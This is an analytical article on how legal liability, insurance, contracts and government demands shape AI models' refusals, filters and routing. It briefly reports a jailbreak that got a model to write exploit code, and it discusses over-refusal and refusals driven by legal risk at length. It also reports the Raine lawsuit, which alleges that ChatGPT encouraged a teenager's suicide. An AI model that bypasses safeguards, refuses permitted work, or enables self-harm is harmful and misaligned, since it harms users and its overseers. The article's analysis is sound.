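# How Liability, Insurance, Procurement and App Store Rules Shape What AI Models Refuse

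## What a refusal is and where it is built

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, respond to text with text, but they do not do everything people ask. For example, someone who asks for the full lyrics of a recent hit song may well not get them from any of the big providers, and the reason will differ between products.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's document on how its models should act has a rule headed "Respect creators and their rights", which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A model trained to follow that rule should decline to print a song's lyrics. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, where separate software checks the model's answers before the customer sees them. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* describes how this software blocks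 the display of "protected material", which includes song lyrics, articles and recipes. The model may therefore write out every verse without the customer seeing any of them. Google's Gemini can stop partway through an answer and return the code RECITATION, which Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* defines as "potential recitation".

AI developers decide what their models refuse, but courts, customers, insurers, governments and app stores can make some refusals costly and others compulsory. For example, song owners can sue, so a company that sells AI to other businesses has to work out who pays if they do. A channel is a route by which an outside party's legal or commercial terms change what a model refuses. To trace a channel, it helps to know where in the product the refusal is built, because a court order or contract may apply to only one part of the product.

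### Refusals, partial answers and over-refusals

A refusal is a model's declining, wholly or partly, to do what a user asks. Partial refusals are hard to classify. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the replies by whether they delivered all of the requested output, a recognisable part of it, or none. They ignored what a model said it would do, since models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, complied partly in 4%, and delivered nothing the user had asked for in 77%. In the other 2%, a safety filter blocked the request and no model's reply came back.

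Other researchers define refusal differently. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "partial refusal" for a reply that does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer or an ethical remark. A complete set of instructions with a warning therefore counts as full compliance in one study and partial refusal in the other, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

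Over-refusal is refusal of a request that the developer's own rules would allow, so outsiders need to know those rules to identify it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) made this easier for OpenAI's models by presenting one part of the spec, "Stay in bounds", as covering all the reasons the company intends its models to refuse. A refusal with no basis in that part is a mistake on OpenAI's own terms. Software outside the model can over-refuse too. In June 2026 a programmer complained on Google's developer forum, in a post titled *finishReason*, that the recitation check, a safeguard against copying other people's text, kept cutting off a legal assistant while it summarised leases and police reports that its users had uploaded themselves. A single complaint doesn't establish how often this happens.

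### The layers

The deepest place to build a refusal is in the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI does it. First, researchers attach a written safety policy to a request and have a model reason through the policy before it answers. They then take the policy text away and train on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that the model learns to apply the policy without having it in front of it. In a second stage the model makes its own attempts, and each attempt earns a reward r:

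r = h × s

Here h scores how helpful the reply is and s how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. A dangerous reply with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare "I can't help with that" may have a perfect s but still get little reward because h is low. The model therefore gets the most reward on a risky request by giving a safe partial answer or a refusal that offers an alternative.

OpenAI's older method trained models to either comply or refuse, and the result depended on how the request was worded. The company's o3 model gave full electrical specifications for setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". GPT-5, trained with the newer method, withheld the figures even when the request sounded innocent, but pointed to fire-safety standards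 and offered a circuit template without numbers.

Changing a model's weights requires more training. Only the developer can do this unless it has published the weights, in which case anyone with the hardware can retrain a copy. Outsiders see little besides the model's replies, and the reasons models give are poor clues to where a refusal came from. Li and colleagues found that 70% of refusals appealed to ethics or harm and only 6% to the provider's rules. If a company's lawyers had asked for a refusal, the user would probably read a moral objection.

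Developers set out what training should achieve in a behaviour document, a written account of how the model should act. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opens with three goals, one of which is to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". OpenAI therefore admits in general terms that legal risk shapes the document, but the stated goal doesn't identify which rules it shaped. The company can revise the text at any time and has published several versions, including ones in February, October and December 2025. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that dozens of employees have contributed text and that legal staff are among those who give input.

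Outsiders can examine this layer more easily than any other because they can compare two versions of the document. But editing the document does not by itself change a model's answers. OpenAI usually writes it for zero to three months ahead, and concedes that training can lag behind the text or teach the model something that contradicts it. The public version may also leave out details.

A system prompt works much faster. The developer or the business deploying the model places these instructions before a conversation, and a new prompt can take effect with the next conversation. The Model Spec ranks the instructions a model receives. "Root" rules apply everywhere, and no message can override them. System messages, which only OpenAI can send, rank next, followed by the instructions of businesses that build on the model, and then the user's. A bank could tell its assistant to discuss only banking,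 and the model should then refuse a customer who wants a poem, even though OpenAI does not object to poems. The customer may never learn why. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about system messages or a business's instructions, and that businesses may not know about system messages. It promises to be open about significant changes it makes through system messages.

Filters are separate software that blocks or replaces a model's input or output. Their makers can change them without changing the model's weights. A draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for US civilian agencies, also distinguishes filters from weights. Anthropic calls its filters classifiers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to catch some requests it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" lets fewer harmful requests through but causes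 over-refusal. Filters can change quickly. Anthropic announced a new one for Claude Fable 5 on 30 June 2026, eighteen days after the US government had objected to a way around the old one.

Customers have limited control over filters. According to a reply on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's help site, Azure customers can adjust settings but need special approval to switch off the default filter. Google Cloud lists some filters that customers cannot configure, including the one for sensitive personal information. When a Google filter blocks a response, it removes the content and returns a code with the reason. The business that runs the application can read that code, but the user may see only a generic error, as the legal assistant's users did.

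Routing sends a flagged request to another model instead of declining it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it routed requests flagged by its classifiers to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic tells users when this happens, and said it happens in under 5% of sessions. It can adjust the routing as quickly as it can adjust the classifiers. It is unclear whether this counts as a refusal, because Opus may answer in full, so the user loses quality more than content. A study that counts only "yes" and "no" would miss that loss.

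It can be measured, though, because Anthropic also offers the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, compared the scores that Anthropic published for version 5.1 of each and found that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark. The blogger attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Outsiders can rarely rule out training as the cause of such a gap, but here they can because the weights are identical.

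The last layer is the account, which determines who may use Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply through verification programmes. Rules can also depend on the user's age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. A provider can change access within hours. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with immediate effect. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. A shutdown like that is public, but less conspicuous differences between accounts are hard to detect from outside, since a tester with an ordinary adult account can't see what a fifteen-year-old gets.

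### Why a usage policy is not a refusal

Developers also publish usage policies, contract terms that restrict what customers may use a model for. Under OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, someone who breaks the rules may lose access to the service, but that penalty does not itself make the model refuse a request.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from 2024, gives the example of a small shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The ideal reply lists them, and "I can't help with that" is the wrong reply. A thief could ask the same question in the same words, and the model would still answer, even though the contract forbids that use. OpenAI treats this as human misuse, which falls under the usage policies and may lead to action against the account.

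The classifier may also intervene in uses the contract allows, such as debugging ordinary code with Fable 5. So if a government or an insurer persuades a developer to rewrite its usage policy, this may change who can be sued or cut off without changing any of the model's answers. And if a customer negotiates broader permission in the contract, the model may still refuse.

### Liability, indemnity, exclusions and procurement clauses

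Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to obey a court's order about it. The order can matter more than the payment, because a judge may require a change to the product.

An indemnity is a promise by one party to a contract to cover the other's legal losses, usually on conditions, which can include requirements for the software itself. Microsoft offers customers protection against copyright claims, and its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the safeguards they must have in place, including the detector for protected material that catches song lyrics. A customer can still seek looser filtering, but doing so puts that protection at risk.

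Liability insurance passes such losses to an insurer in return for a premium. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the cover. A firm whose policy excludes harm caused by AI output must pay for that harm itself, which gives it a reason to prefer a cautious model, though it may not act on that reason.

A procurement clause is a term that a buyer, often a government, writes into a purchase contract. It can require refusals or forbid them. Some clauses are flow-downs, which a main contractor must impose on its own suppliers, so they can bind a model developer that has no contract with the government.

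### Four kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence can help show whether one of these pressures changed a model. A written demand, such as a court filing or a contract clause, proves that someone wanted a change. A company statement proves what the company was willing to say in public. A new, dated version of a rule or system, such as a behaviour document, proves that the rule or system changed. Only a measured change in behaviour, found by putting the same requests to the product before and after, shows that users now get different answers.

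The Fable 5 episode supplies all four. The demand was the order of 12 June, which came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. The company's statement followed on 30 June, and the model returned with the new classifier on 1 July. On behaviour, Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and flags harmless coding requests more often than before. It gives no figure for the second effect, the one most users would notice. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged them extremely strong. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, repeats the 99% figure and attributes it to the company, so this kind of press coverage helps to establish dates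 but does not independently confirm the figure.

The case for cause and effect is strong here, because Anthropic says it trained the classifier in response to the report, working closely with the government, and the classifier targets the behaviour in the report. A comparison of Fable 5 in July with Anthropic's models of the previous spring would show many new refusals, but most of them may have had nothing to do with the order. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model at its launch, three days before the order.

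Usually the link is weaker. Suppose an insurer had written to OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for fewer blunt refusals and more careful partial answers. GPT-5, released that August, behaved that way. The letter would appear to have caused the change, but Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the failings of the old training method, and the work must have been under way before any such letter. OpenAI lists public feedback, problems found in testing, revised safety policies and new products among the usual sources of changes to its Model Spec. Any of these can occur in the same month as a lawsuit. A lawsuit can also prompt a revised safety policy, in which case the company's explanation would be true but incomplete.

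The absence of a claim does not settle the cause either, since a developer may tighten a model because it expects one. Statistical tests can show that a shift in refusals is too large to be chance, but not what caused it. Comparison with companies that faced no such demand provides better evidence of the cause. For example, Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and that by early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4%. They could not determine whether the companies intended this, but a demand made only to OpenAI would poorly explain the change, since Anthropic's models changed too.

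## How developers weigh legal exposure

Before anyone sues, a developer can estimate what an answer might cost in court, compare that with what the answer earns, and train the model to refuse where the risk outweighs the gain. Developers probably don't make this calculation for each request, but it helps explain what would make a company more or less willing to let its model answer.

### A threshold for refusing

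Suppose an answer has a chance p of leading to a legal claim, and the claim would cause a loss L, of which the developer bears a share s. Answering brings the developer a gain v, while refusing annoys the user at a cost c. A developer that cares only about its own money refuses when

p × s × L > v + c

The left side is the average legal cost of answering, and the right side is the cost of refusing, which is the v the developer gives up plus the c it pays. Dividing both sides by s × L shows that the developer refuses when p is above the threshold (v + c) ÷ (s × L).

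The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answering earns the developer one cent, but a claim over the answer would cost $1 million. The developer has no insurance, so it would bear the whole loss, and the user wouldn't mind a refusal. The developer therefore does better by refusing if the chance of a claim is greater than $0.01 ÷ $1,000,000, or 1 in 100 million.

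The user may value the answer at far more than a cent. If it is worth $1 to the user, a developer that counted this benefit instead of its own gain would keep answering until the chance of a claim reached 1 in a million. When the chance is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million, refusing saves the developer money, but the user loses more than the developer saves.

| Invented case | Gain from answering plus cost of refusing | Loss the developer bears | Threshold for refusing |
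|---|---|---|---|
| Developer counts only its own gain | $0.01 | $1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Developer counts the user's benefit instead | $1 | $1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Annoying the user costs the developer 4 cents | $0.05 | $1 million | 5 in 100 million |
| Insurance leaves the developer $100,000 of the loss | $0.01 | $100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

A developer can write rules that require a model to refuse even when refusing does users more harm than good. Such refusals are not necessarily over-refusals, because they follow the rules, and a researcher who tested the model against those rules would find nothing wrong.

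The developer also has to choose a rule before it knows who is asking. Suppose 100 requests look alike, but 99 carry no legal risk and one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a $1 million claim. Answering them all would earn the developer $1 and cost it $10 on average, so it refuses all 100, even though the answers would have been worth $100 to the users. If it could pick out the risky request, it would answer the other 99, so better detection reduces refusals without any change in the law. The safety margin in Anthropic's filters involves a similar tradeoff, though the company's stated aim there is to prevent harm, not legal claims.

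A developer can also have the model give a partial answer. Suppose a full answer about the two medicines has a 3 in 100 million chance of leading to a claim, so that it costs three cents on average and earns one. A vaguer reply that sends the user to a pharmacist might earn 0.8 cents and cost half a cent. The developer would then choose the vague reply, because it makes a small profit while the full answer loses money and a refusal makes nothing. Legal pressure may therefore produce many hedged answers that a count of refusals would miss.

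The model is crude in some important ways. One badly trained behaviour can lead to thousands of claims at once, and a court may order a change to the product as well as a payment. The formula also treats refusing as legally safe, even though a refusal can breach a customer's contract. Above all, nobody can estimate p with anything near the precision of 1 in 100 million. A company's lawyers are more likely to sort requests into rough groups, such as medical dosing or song lyrics, and ask which groups have already led to lawsuits.

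### How much of the loss the developer bears

Insurance lowers s, which in the table makes the developer ten times more tolerant of risk. The premium can offset some of this if the insurer charges more for a model that answers dangerous questions.

A contract can lower s much further. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks terms of service, quotes a clause from Anthropic's consumer terms that limits the company's total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous twelve months. If the user in the example had paid nothing, the developer could lose at most $100 to that user, and the threshold would be 1 in 10,000. A developer that trusted such a clause would have little legal reason to refuse its own users anything.

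Relying on the clause that far would be unwise, because it applies only to the extent the law permits and covers claims under the terms, which a stranger injured by a user never accepted. In a prospectus for its planned share offering, Anthropic warned that the caps in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which cites Reuters.

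Insolvency lowers s too, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If its assets A are smaller than the loss L, then s = A ÷ L. A developer with $10 million that faces a $1 billion claim bears 1% of the loss, and the victims or their insurers bear the rest. Its threshold is 1 in a billion, the same as for any claim of $10 million or more. If the company has only $10,000 left, the threshold rises to 1 in a million, so a start-up close to bankruptcy has much less to lose from a risky answer than a rich company does.

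*Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that Anthropic held $112 billion in cash and equivalents and another $19 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Anthropic could therefore pay nearly all of the damages in any ordinary lawsuit, even before insurance. If a catastrophe did $1 trillion of damage, these funds would cover at most 13% of it, and probably less, because Anthropic's suppliers would want the same money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

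The possibility of insolvency matters less for refusals than one might expect. Even with s at 0.13, meaning the developer would pay only 13% of a trillion-dollar claim, a developer that earns a cent from an answer should refuse if the chance of such a claim exceeds about 1 in 13 trillion. Insolvency is a greater concern for whether victims would be paid, or whether a company spends enough on safety, than for whether a wealthy developer would let its model explain how to make a weapon.

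### Collateral censorship

Legal scholars described the gap between the developer's interest and the user's long before chatbots existed. They call the result collateral censorship, which occurs when a private company suppresses some of the speech it carries for others because it fears liability. In *Election Speech and Collateral Censorship*, Sadeghi gives the example of a billboard company that refused to display a nonprofit's campaign advertisement after being threatened with legal action.

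Under the common law, Sadeghi explains, the speaker and the intermediary are equally liable for what a message contains, but they don't gain equally from it. The nonprofit wanted to influence an election, while the billboard company stood to earn some rent, which it could also earn from a car dealer. WordDisk's *Collateral censorship* explains that an intermediary is likely to censor more readily than the speaker would because it is less invested in the speech. In the formula, both face the same L, but the intermediary has a much smaller v. Kreimer (2006), writing about internet companies, calls this the problem of "the weakest link", because someone who wants to silence a speaker can threaten whichever company in the chain cares least.

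The usual remedy is immunity. Section 230, a US law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, Wu (2011) argues that courts have set the limits of this protection inconsistently because they have largely lost sight of its purpose. Wu would base the limits on where the conditions for harmful collateral censorship exist.

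The economic half of this theory fits AI developers well. The user wants the answer, but the developer earns very little from it and could lose a lot of money if someone brings a claim. The legal half applies less clearly. A billboard company displays a message that its customer wrote, but a chatbot composes the answer itself, so it is hard to say that "someone else" provided the information. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic says it is unsettled whether the law would treat AI systems like online platforms at all. Developers may therefore lack the immunity that intermediaries have, even though they have the same reasons to suppress speech.

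The theory of collateral censorship explains well why a developer would err towards refusing, but not how large the error is, which depends on v, c and p. It also doesn't follow from the theory that developers should get immunity. A billboard company can do little with a risky advertisement except display it or turn it down, whereas a developer can train its model to give a safer answer, and the prospect of paying for harm is one reason to do so. Immunity would remove that reason along with the reason to refuse too much, and it would leave injured people uncompensated.

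### Whether competition corrects it

One reply is that developers already lose money by refusing needlessly. Kreimer's article has a section called "The Coasian Counter and Its Limits", after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people who can bargain easily will reach an efficient outcome whoever the law holds liable. Applied to chatbots, this means a user who values an answer at $1 could pay the developer to take the risk. If the chance of a $1 million claim is 1 in 10 million, the expected cost is ten cents, and both sides would gain from a price of, say, 20 cents.

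Developers and users don't negotiate a price for each answer, and a developer can't easily tell which users will be grateful for an answer and which will sue over it. The closest thing to such a negotiation is special access for verified customers, as with Claude Mythos.

Competition can also work without bargaining, because an annoyed user can switch to another chatbot. The developer's expected loss from such switching, per refusal, is c. In the table, a c of four cents raises the threshold fivefold, but the threshold would have to rise a hundredfold to match the user's interest, which requires a c of 99 cents. If each lost customer costs the developer $100 in future profit, about one refusal in a hundred would have to drive a customer away. That rate seems high for a casual user who gets one unhelpful reply about medicines, but it may be too low for a business whose software stops working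 whenever the model refuses.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that it has good reason to worry about business customers. Kedrosky reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and these customers can send their next request elsewhere. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company also depends on a small number of large customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical use. That is some evidence that customers compare models and act on the results, but it doesn't separate the effect of refusals from that of other differences in model quality.

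Competition alone may not keep developers from refusing too much, for two reasons. Rival developers face much the same law, so they may all refuse the same question, in which case switching doesn't help the user. Users may also not notice that a chatbot has held something back. Someone who reads "I can't help with that" knows to try another chatbot, but someone who gets a vague answer may assume there was nothing more to say. If developers lose users over blunt refusals but not over vague answers, they will tend to give vague answers instead.

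### Legal harm in the behaviour documents

The 12 February, 11 April and 27 October 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec use the same wording for the goal of protecting the company from legal harm. They list it alongside the goal of empowering developers and users, so OpenAI considers both. OpenAI describes the protection as a way to keep its "license to operate", which a company can lose through a ban or public hostility as well as through damages.

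OpenAI left that sentence unchanged between February and October, whatever legal trouble it met. The goal therefore can't explain why particular rules changed in those months, although lawyers may have applied it more strictly. OpenAI's later article about how it writes the document shortens the goal to "Maintain OpenAI's license to operate", but this is only a summary, so it isn't evidence that the company dropped the legal part.

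OpenAI has also acknowledged that restrictions have drawbacks. When it announced the February version, it promised users freedom to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm. That version also commits the company to protecting itself from lawsuits.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on the downsides of refusing. The official text of *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats models that are "unsafe or insufficiently beneficial" as failures with the same likely causes, and asks Claude to be exceptionally helpful as well as honest and caring. A copy on an unofficial website states more bluntly that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and that the risk of too much caution is "just as real" as the risk of harm.

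In the same unofficial copy, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh reputational, legal, political and financial harms to the company, which it calls "liability harms", alongside harms to users and the world. It also lists damage to Anthropic's reputation as an indirect result of being unhelpful, so the company's reputation can be a reason to answer as well as a reason to refuse. The copy may reproduce an earlier draft, so it is weaker evidence of current policy than the official constitution.

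If the copy is accurate, the two companies assign the legal judgement to different parties. OpenAI addresses its goal to itself ("we need to"), so its staff weigh legal risk when they write the rules. Anthropic would have Claude weigh it during the conversation, along with the benefit to the user. If training worked, Claude's threshold should then be closer to the example's 1 in a million than to its 1 in 100 million. But Anthropic can also give Claude more specific guidelines. According to the official web version, these should never conflict with the constitution, but they could include a rule written to avoid lawsuits without contradicting the main text.

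These passages show that developers consider legal harm, lost goodwill and the user's benefit, which supports the model, but they don't show how much weight each one gets. None of them contains a number, so a company that refuses requests when the chance of a claim reaches 1 in 100 million could publish the same sentences as one that refuses only when it reaches 1 in 100.

### Anthropic's share-offering filing

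A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first tell investors what could hurt its business. Anthropic did so in an S-1, the standard registration form, which it made public on 26 October 2026. An amended version followed on 2 November (Tsai, 2026, *Anthropic S-1*). Because investors can sue over risks that a company hides, it has equally strong reasons to be candid and to list every risk its lawyers can identify.

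In Anthropic's IPO filing, risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages, by Ortutay's count. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The length means little, though, because long lists of risks are common in such filings, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

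The contents are more useful, because several correspond to terms in the formula. According to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), Anthropic expects it could face claims for product liability, negligence, breaches of consumer protection law and failure to warn. These claims could arise from what its models write, what its agents do or how customers use them. Anthropic adds that courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service. In the US, the maker of a defective product may have to pay for an injury even if it took reasonable care, while a service provider usually pays only if it was careless. A ruling that Claude is a product could therefore raise p for every risky answer.

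A failure-to-warn claim gives a developer a different incentive from the others. The plaintiff alleges that nobody mentioned the danger, so the easiest defence is to include a warning. A developer worried mainly about such claims would train its model to answer with a warning, and would have less reason to withhold the answer.

Anthropic also told investors that the business would suffer if its "model guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent such misuse", as quoted by Ortutay. According to the Free Press Journal, it disclosed that people had already used its models in ways that could lead to self-harm or violence despite the safeguards. The filing covers a risk of refusing as well as these risks of answering too much. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not agree. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning,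 tied to this dispute, that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. The company refused during a negotiation, rather than the model during a conversation, but the case shows that c can be far more than four cents.

An agent with access to a customer's systems might delete data or move money, which may be hard to undo, so L can be large. The gain is larger too. If a task earns the developer $50 and might cause a $1 million loss (invented numbers again), the threshold is 1 in 20,000, so the developer is far more willing to accept it than the one-cent question about medicines. But a long task includes thousands of separate actions, and a small risk in each can add up to more than 1 in 20,000.

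It is also unclear who would pay for an agent's mistake. The Free Press Journal reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own. He suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct the agents, but questioned whether an innocent user should answer for an unforeseen result. A developer could therefore bear anywhere from almost none of the loss to all of it. Almazora reports that in October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic a compulsory demand for information on subjects including product safety, though such a demand does not order a company to change its model.

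The size of a potential loss also matters. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to a CNBC report that Tsai quotes, or about $1 million every twelve minutes. A single million-dollar claim would therefore matter little to the company. It would worry more about a ruling that thousands of other plaintiffs could use, or a catastrophe so large that "no single insurer" could cover it, in the words Nolan quotes. Refusals aimed at legal risk should therefore cluster around very large harms and harms that many people could suffer in the same way. A risk factor can't confirm this, because it is a disclosure to investors about what might happen and contains no instructions for the engineers who train Claude.

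### The October 2025 advice wording

In the autumn of 2025, many people thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT refuse some requests in order to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI's usage policies, updated on 29 October, barred customers from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The betting platform Kalshi then posted that ChatGPT would no longer provide health or legal advice. *'No Change In Our Terms', ChatGPT Exec Denies Reports Of Restrictions* (Kanchwala, 2025) describes several reports that linked new restrictions to worries about liability.

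Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, wrote that claims of a ban on legal and health advice were untrue, that the rule on such advice was not new and that the model's behaviour "remains unchanged", as Roth reported in *No, ChatGPT hasn't added a ban on giving legal and health advice*. Kalshi deleted its post. OpenAI's change log describes the October update as a move to one set of policies for all its products and shows no recent change on sensitive topics, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*.

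The policy's wording gives a good reason to believe the company. The policy allows tailored advice when a professional is involved, but a model cannot distinguish a solicitor from a tenant. If OpenAI had enforced the rule through refusals, it would have had to turn away lawyers and doctors whom the policy permits to use the product.

Evidence from people using ChatGPT is weaker. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, mentions journalists' tests in which ChatGPT continued to draft legal documents. These tests count against a complete ban but don't rule out a smaller change, such as more warnings or vaguer advice. Ruling that out would require comparing responses to the same requests before and after 29 October. Singhal's statement also covers only the time he made it.

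People who suspected a legal motive behind the policy may have been right, even though they were wrong about how the model would behave. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, told clients that the tools would still answer legal and medical questions, and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability for the answers. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, called the change "just a shift in liability".

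Such a shift lowers s in the formula, which makes the developer more willing to answer. If the clause lets OpenAI pass half of its expected losses to users who broke the rules, the threshold in the example doubles from 1 in 100 million to 2 in 100 million, and some questions that were too risky become worth answering. A company with stricter terms may therefore be able to offer a more permissive model, whereas Kalshi assumed in its post that stricter terms meant a stricter model. The terms have this effect only if courts accept them as a defence, and Roberts doubted that anyone knew whether courts would. If courts reject that defence, OpenAI bears the whole loss and has more reason to make ChatGPT refuse.

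## Lawsuits and laws on self-harm conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court. The parents claim that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's plans and gave him detailed instructions in his final hours, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the family's legal teams. They argue that the model should have refused, and base much of their case on OpenAI's own documents about model behaviour.

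### The Raine family's case

The family claims wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. The strict liability claim requires them to prove a harmful defect but not carelessness. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the test they rely on, under which a product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

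The Raines also argue that OpenAI had a safer design available. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that the company already uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Self-harm risk is harder to detect, because software can compare song lyrics with a known text, while a question about a dangerous dose could come from a nurse, a novelist or a teenager in crisis. But the Raines claim that OpenAI's systems did detect how severe Adam's conversations had become and did not end them, Fortune (2025) reports.

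The family wants court orders as well as money. In the original complaint, they ask that ChatGPT be required to have age verification, parental controls and alerts to parents, to refuse questions about suicide methods in a way users can't get around, and to end conversations about such methods automatically. If the family won all of this, a court order would set part of ChatGPT's refusal rules.

In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference, according to their lawyers' summary, *News Alert* (2025). They now allege that OpenAI weakened its self-harm rules twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep users engaged. Anyone can check part of this accusation because OpenAI published the rules.

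### OpenAI's rules from 2022 to 2025

| Date | What OpenAI's documents instructed | What only the Raines allege |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | ChatGPT should decline requests for inappropriate content | This meant refusing self-harm conversations outright |
| 8 May 2024 | The model must not encourage or enable self-harm. By default, it should not "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI put staying in the conversation first, to increase engagement |
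| 12 February 2025 | The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm remains. By default, the model should "never change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI downgraded the ban to a duty of care about imminent harm |

The earliest document is a set of guidelines dated July 2022, which OpenAI updated that December (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI published part of them and explained their purpose in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). Human reviewers followed the guidelines when they rated possible answers, and the model learned from the ratings. The lawyers quote an instruction to "provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'" and treat it as covering all conversations about self-harm. The examples Fortune quotes are requests for content that promotes hate or glorifies violence. Such a rule would cover someone who asks for a text glorifying suicide, but it doesn't obviously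 cover someone who writes that they want to die.

The first Model Spec, which survives in a copy titled OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec*, contains both of the instructions that the lawyers quote from May 2024. OpenAI ranked the ban on enabling self-harm above the instruction to stay in the conversation, although the lawyers call the ban a secondary directive. The ban was one of the rules, which no user or business could override. Users and businesses could override the instruction to stay, which was a default that referred the reader back to the ban.

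The lawyers could have put more emphasis on an exception elsewhere in that draft. OpenAI told the model never to refuse to analyse or transform material the user had supplied, "notwithstanding the rules stated above". Read literally, this exception overrode the ban on enabling self-harm whenever a user uploaded something and asked for an opinion on it.

In February 2025 OpenAI moved the self-harm ban into a section called "Take extra care in risky situations", but the ban kept the highest level of authority. The sample reply to a user who asks about methods is a sympathetic refusal with a crisis line number. OpenAI also narrowed the exception for user-supplied material so that it no longer overrode the ban. The lawyers treat the section's heading as the new rule and argue that ChatGPT could now discuss methods as long as death wasn't imminent, but the text doesn't support this. The word "imminent"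 comes mainly from a neighbouring rule about dangers such as gas leaks. The lawyers are right that the instruction to keep talking became firmer, changing from "should not" to "should never".

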